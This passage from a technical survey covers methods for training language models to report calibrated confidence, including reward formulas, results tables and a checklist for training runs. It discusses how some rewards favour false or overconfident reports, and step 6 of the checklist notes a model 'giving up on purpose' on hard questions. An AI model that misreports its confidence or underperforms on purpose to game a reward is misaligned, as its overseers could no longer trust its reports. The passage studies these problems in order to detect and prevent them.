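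The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to imitate given text (supervised fine-tuning) before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each with a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's outcome. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for the right responses and 30% for the wrong ones, which averages to 60%. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers draw equally many responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these responses, but learns the reasoning and answer only from the right ones.

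The table shows results for five kinds of confidence training, each without and with CalibSFT beforehand. The five are RLCR; Rewarding Doubt, which trains only the confidence; DCPO, which gives the answer and the confidence separate rewards; and CoCA and C3RL, which train the answer and the confidence together.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
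|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every figure improved, and accuracy rose by a little over one point on average. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14, but AUROC on other subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the two stages have different effects. Even RLCR with CalibSFT was weak on other subjects, with a Brier score of 0.23. Always reporting 46% confidence, the average accuracy there, would have scored about 0.25.

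CalibSFT also gives the model thousands of labelled examples of its own successes and failures, which could improve its reports by themselves, so the gains don't prove that a wider range of starting values helped. The halfway target also teaches a model to state 30% confidence even when it recognizes that its answer to the question above is wrong and should state a confidence near zero. Later training on a Brier reward can correct this.

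Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model before RLCR on 500 examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the analysis of uncertainty. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the model forgot some of what it knew. CalibSFT may have avoided this because it trained the model on text the model had written itself.

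### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can favor a false report over an honest one. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no events with the log score as the reward. Their synthetic data had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and the model they trained on it was a table of probabilities for 99 possible reports. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene with CRISPR, a technique for altering genes or their activity, would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

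| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

With the division, the synthetic model learned to output 99% for every category whose chance was above 50% and 1% for every category whose chance was below 50%. Clipping had no comparable effect. Without the division, ECE was only 0.005 even with an extremely tight clipping range of 0.001.

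Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the reward is the Brier score. Half the responses in a group give a probability of 70%, and the other half give 90%.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Standard deviation | Advantage of 90% without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.04 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −1 |
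| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | | −0.02 | +0.40 |

An overconfident report scores a little better than an honest one when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. With two reports in a group, the division preserves only the order of their scores, so the gain and the loss become the same size. The 90% report then comes out ahead on average because the event usually happens. The plain-gap penalty favors overconfidence for the same reason.

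*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for large groups. Training acts as if each outcome's probability were divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, 0.7/0.04 = 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 = 1.875, so the update favours reports near 17.5/(17.5 + 1.875), or 90%.

For yes-or-no events, this formula and the derivative test show why the error keeps growing. If the reports cluster closely around c, rewards vary c/(1 − c) times as much when the event fails as when it happens. The division therefore multiplies the true odds by the odds of the current report. At a true chance of 70%, a model already reporting about 70% is pushed towards 84%, then towards 93%, and never settles below 100%. This holds for any smooth strictly proper reward, so replacing the log score with the Brier score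 doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for both scores and found a similar bias.

With more than two outcomes, the distortion can make forecasts either too extreme or too flat. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations of their rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Training then pushes the forecast towards 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and has a different favourite. Ye and colleagues tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched news articles before forecasting real events. They trained it on the Brier score and on the log score, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Under both rewards, the division made both scores progressively worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. The harm was mainly to calibration, and the forecasts in these runs were too extreme.

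### Confidence in the model's own answers

In all these experiments, every response in a group shares one outcome: the gene either had a strong effect or did not. When a model answers questions and states its confidence, a group usually contains both right and wrong answers. The same standard deviation then applies to both, and in a large group it hardly depends on whether any particular response was right. Dividing by it scales the rewards of right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the honest report stays the best one for that question.

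The problem returns when every answer in a group is right. With groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time on a question the model gets right 90% of the time. Suppose half the responses in such a group state 90% confidence and half state 95%. Their rewards under RLCR are 0.99 and 0.9975, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this tiny difference into advantages of −1 and +1. In a group with one wrong answer, the standard deviation is about 0.6. Stating 95% instead of 90% on that wrong answer lowers the reward by 0.09, which is only about 0.15 after the division, compared with a gap of 2 in the all-right group. The push towards 95% is therefore much stronger than the push against it. On questions the model nearly always gets wrong, groups without a right answer push confidence towards zero in the same way. Larger groups help, since with 32 responses only 3% of groups would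 be entirely right.

Dropping such groups because they contribute nothing under a correctness-only reward creates a bias of its own. In the groups that remain, only 82% of the answers are right, so a strictly proper reward would teach the model to state 82% when the true figure is 90%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, for correctness rewards in groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the resulting bias in the advantages without removing it.

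The division also changes how much each question counts. Under a correctness-only reward, a question with success rate p is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a 50% success rate and 4.6 at 95%. RLCR's reward weights the two questions in the same ratio if the model states the same confidence on both. A model that can't tell them apart should state their average success rate, 72.5%, on each, but the weighting raises the stated confidence to about 81%. If the success rates were 50% and 5%, the weighting would lower it.

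So the result carries over partly, and most strongly with small groups and questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. There is little direct evidence. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used groups of eight, describe GRPO with the division, and report that RLCR pushed their model's confidence towards extreme values. This is consistent with the result, but showing that the division was the cause would require comparing runs with and without it.

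### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that a single combined reward has a deeper problem. They consider one question, the model's average confidence over its possible responses, and its average accuracy. They assume that the model is overconfident and that its more confident responses are more often right. Under these assumptions, they derive that the direction that most improves calibration lowers accuracy. The inner product of the two gradients, in a metric that accounts for how the parameters affect the model's probabilities, is

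−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ),

where ℓ is the calibration loss, c the average confidence, R whether a response is right, and φ the confidence attached to it. Both factors are positive, so the product is negative.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in half of its responses and is right in 80% of them, and states 70% confidence in the other half and is right in 40% of them. Its average confidence is 82.5% and its accuracy is 60%. The model can lower its average confidence by giving the 95% responses less often. If their share falls from 50% to 40%, average confidence drops to 80%, but accuracy also drops, to 56%.

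The example also shows a gap in the proof. Confidence fell, but the difference between confidence and accuracy grew from 22.5 to 24 points, so calibration got worse. Ma and colleagues define the calibration objective by comparing confidence with the model's current accuracy, but they treat that accuracy as fixed when they take the gradient. With a squared-error loss, restoring the missing term makes the inner product proportional to Var(R) − Cov(R, φ), which is never negative for confidence values between 0 and 1, so the conflict exists only if the accuracy target stays fixed while the model changes.

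RLCR's reward instead compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence loses 0.90 and a right one loses 0.0025, so for an overconfident model the Brier term adds to the reward for answering correctly. The predicted conflict also depends on the assumption about correlation, which is reasonable for any useful confidence report. But if a model states nearly the same number every time, the covariance is close to zero, and so is the predicted conflict.

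Interference could still arise in less fundamental ways. RLCR gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage, so the confidence stated at the end affects the credit for the solution before it. A right solution earns 0.99 if the model then states 90% and 0.19 if it states 10%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, notes that at 0% confidence a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. It proposes reducing the weight of the Brier term to one third, so that right answers always earn at least 2/3 and wrong ones at most 0. Another version guarantees right answers at least 1 point. However, the smaller Brier weight also cuts the penalty for misreporting to a third.

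### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based only on the confidence reward. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, DCPO trains both parts at once.

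DCPO's confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own outcome and the share of right answers in its group, which makes it less noisy than the outcome alone. But a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the median of the possible targets, so the reward isn't strictly proper. Suppose groups have eight responses and a model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, its best report is about 81%. If it gets the question right 30% of the time, its best report is about 19%. The theorem that Ma and colleagues offer in support of DCPO assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't apply to this reward.

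DCPO still did well in their tests. Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over five mathematics benchmarks. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. Using only the group's success rate as the target gave an ECE of 0.209. Using only the response's own outcome gave an ECE of 0.138 but lowered accuracy by two points. The separation could be useful even if the argument for a conflict is wrong, because it stops noise in the confidence reward from affecting the solution.

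### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy, while Damani and colleagues found almost no change. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a further comparison with three random seeds for each method.

| Experiment | Model | Correctness-only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% |
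| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 55.3% |

Much of the loss in Ma and colleagues' main comparison comes from the prompt. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state its confidence in the test, but 57.4% when the prompt asked for it, only 0.9 points above RLCR. With that prompt, RLCR did better on three of the five benchmarks, including MATH-500 (90.2% against 88.0%), and worse only on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. The prompt doesn't explain all the losses. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3% on MATH-500 after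 correctness-only training and 28.8% after RLCR, and accuracy on programming fell too, though these comparisons may have the same mismatch in prompts.

Three of the studies trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems and got different results, so the model and the questions can't be the whole explanation. The training setup is a better candidate. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, sampled 32 responses per question and omitted the division by the standard deviation. Ma and colleagues started from a post-trained model, sampled eight and apparently kept the division. Fan and colleagues also sampled eight and describe GRPO with the division. Small groups make the estimate of each response's advantage noisier, and the confidence term adds more noise. The study that found no loss on Qwen3-8B used the DAPO variant of GRPO.

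RLCR probably causes a loss of zero to three points, but a developer can measure the actual loss only by running correctness-only training in the same setup.

### Reading confidence without sampling it

In all of these methods, the model samples its confidence as text. Fan and colleagues see two disadvantages in this. First, sampling adds variance. A model that should say 70% but says 60% half the time and 80% the other half has a Brier penalty that is on average 0.01 higher than if it always said 70%. Second, the reward only scores the number the model wrote, so it gives no direct information about neighbouring numbers.

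Their method, CREDO (from "confidence readout"), replaces the number with a calculation. After the answer and a written analysis of its uncertainty, the model reaches a fixed position where a program looks at the probabilities of two reserved tokens, H and L. The confidence is

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

Training adjusts c by ordinary regression, which follows the exact gradient of (c − t)². As in DCPO, the target t is the average of the answer's outcome and the group's success rate, but here the error is squared. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer for correctness. A further step gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs most from c, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

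This avoids the problem of rarely stated values, since c can move smoothly through every value without the model having to sample any of them. The gradient contains a factor of c(1 − c), so it would be very small if c started near 99%. But c probably starts far from 99%, because the model has never used the reserved tokens to express high confidence.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The CREDO figures are from a single run, and the others are averages over three.

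| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| CREDO without extra weight on surprises | 72.1% | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The extra weight on surprising outcomes accounts for the gain in accuracy over DCPO, but most of the improvement in confidence reports remains without it. CREDO's finer scale also allowed 372 different cut-offs for deciding which mathematics answers to accept, compared with 15 to 22 for the other trained models. Among the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time and RLCR 95.2%.

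Part of this benefit is available without retraining. Fan and colleagues averaged the digits that each model might have written, weighting each digit by its probability. For the correctness-only model, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, though ECE hardly changed. So the model's digit probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong that the digits it wrote did not convey.

CREDO's number is closer to a report by the model than a separate classifier's output is, because it depends on the analysis the model has just written and training shapes it in the same network that produces the answer. But the model never states the number. It is a ratio of token probabilities that training has turned into an estimate of correctness, and the regression doesn't require the model's wording to agree with it. A model could write "I am certain" while the number is 40%.

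This matters a great deal for someone who reads only the response, but hardly at all for a program that decides which answers a person should check. The readout may be the better tool for such a program. A developer could insert the calculated number into the text, but would then have to check that the surrounding words don't contradict it. Users can't calculate the readout themselves unless the provider gives them access to the token probabilities.

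Fan and colleagues show that, because the target is mixed, even a perfect readout lies between the chance that the answer is right and the question's overall success rate. With equal weights and groups of eight, a certainly wrong answer to a question with a 60% success rate should get a readout of about 26%.

### A checklist for a training run

1. Test the reward's formula as the code computes it, including any clipping and any smoothing of the target. The honest report should be the only best one, and at 0% confidence a right answer should earn at least as much as a wrong one. Before comparing rewards, put them on the same scale. Tan and colleagues rescale theirs so that a right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at 0% earns 0. Without this step, Overconfidence-1000 would be about 1,500 times as large as Overconfidence-4, and the comparison would mostly be about size.

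2. Have the model state its confidence after its answer, in every training response. Measure the starting model with the same prompt, and train a correctness-only model with that prompt for comparison. Otherwise the effect of asking for confidence looks like an effect of the reward.

3. Sample about ten responses to each of several hundred training questions and list the confidence values. If low values are rare even on wrong answers, fine-tune the model on its own responses with a balanced range of confidence targets. Then check accuracy on other subjects before going on.

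4. Turn off the division by the standard deviation but keep subtracting the group's mean. Keep the groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they are part of the evidence about how often the model succeeds. The learning rate may need adjusting, since the size of the reward now affects the size of the updates.

5. Start with RLCR's reward and as many responses per question as the budget allows. If accuracy falls behind the correctness-only model by more than the difference between seeds, give the answer and the confidence separate rewards. Use the Brier score for the confidence, not the absolute difference.

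6. During training, track accuracy on the hardest questions, AUROC, and the share of responses with the most common confidence value. Falling accuracy on hard questions together with confidence near zero suggests that the model is giving up on purpose, so stop the run and check the weight of the confidence term. If ECE falls while AUROC stays flat and one value dominates, return to step 3.

7. If the finished model's reports are well calibrated on average but too coarse to rank answers, average over the digit probabilities. Train a separate readout only if that isn't enough and the application can use a number that the model doesn't write.

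8. Judge the finished model by the same tests as after correctness-only training, including harder questions, unfamiliar subjects and several training seeds. If users will see the confidence in words, test the words too.
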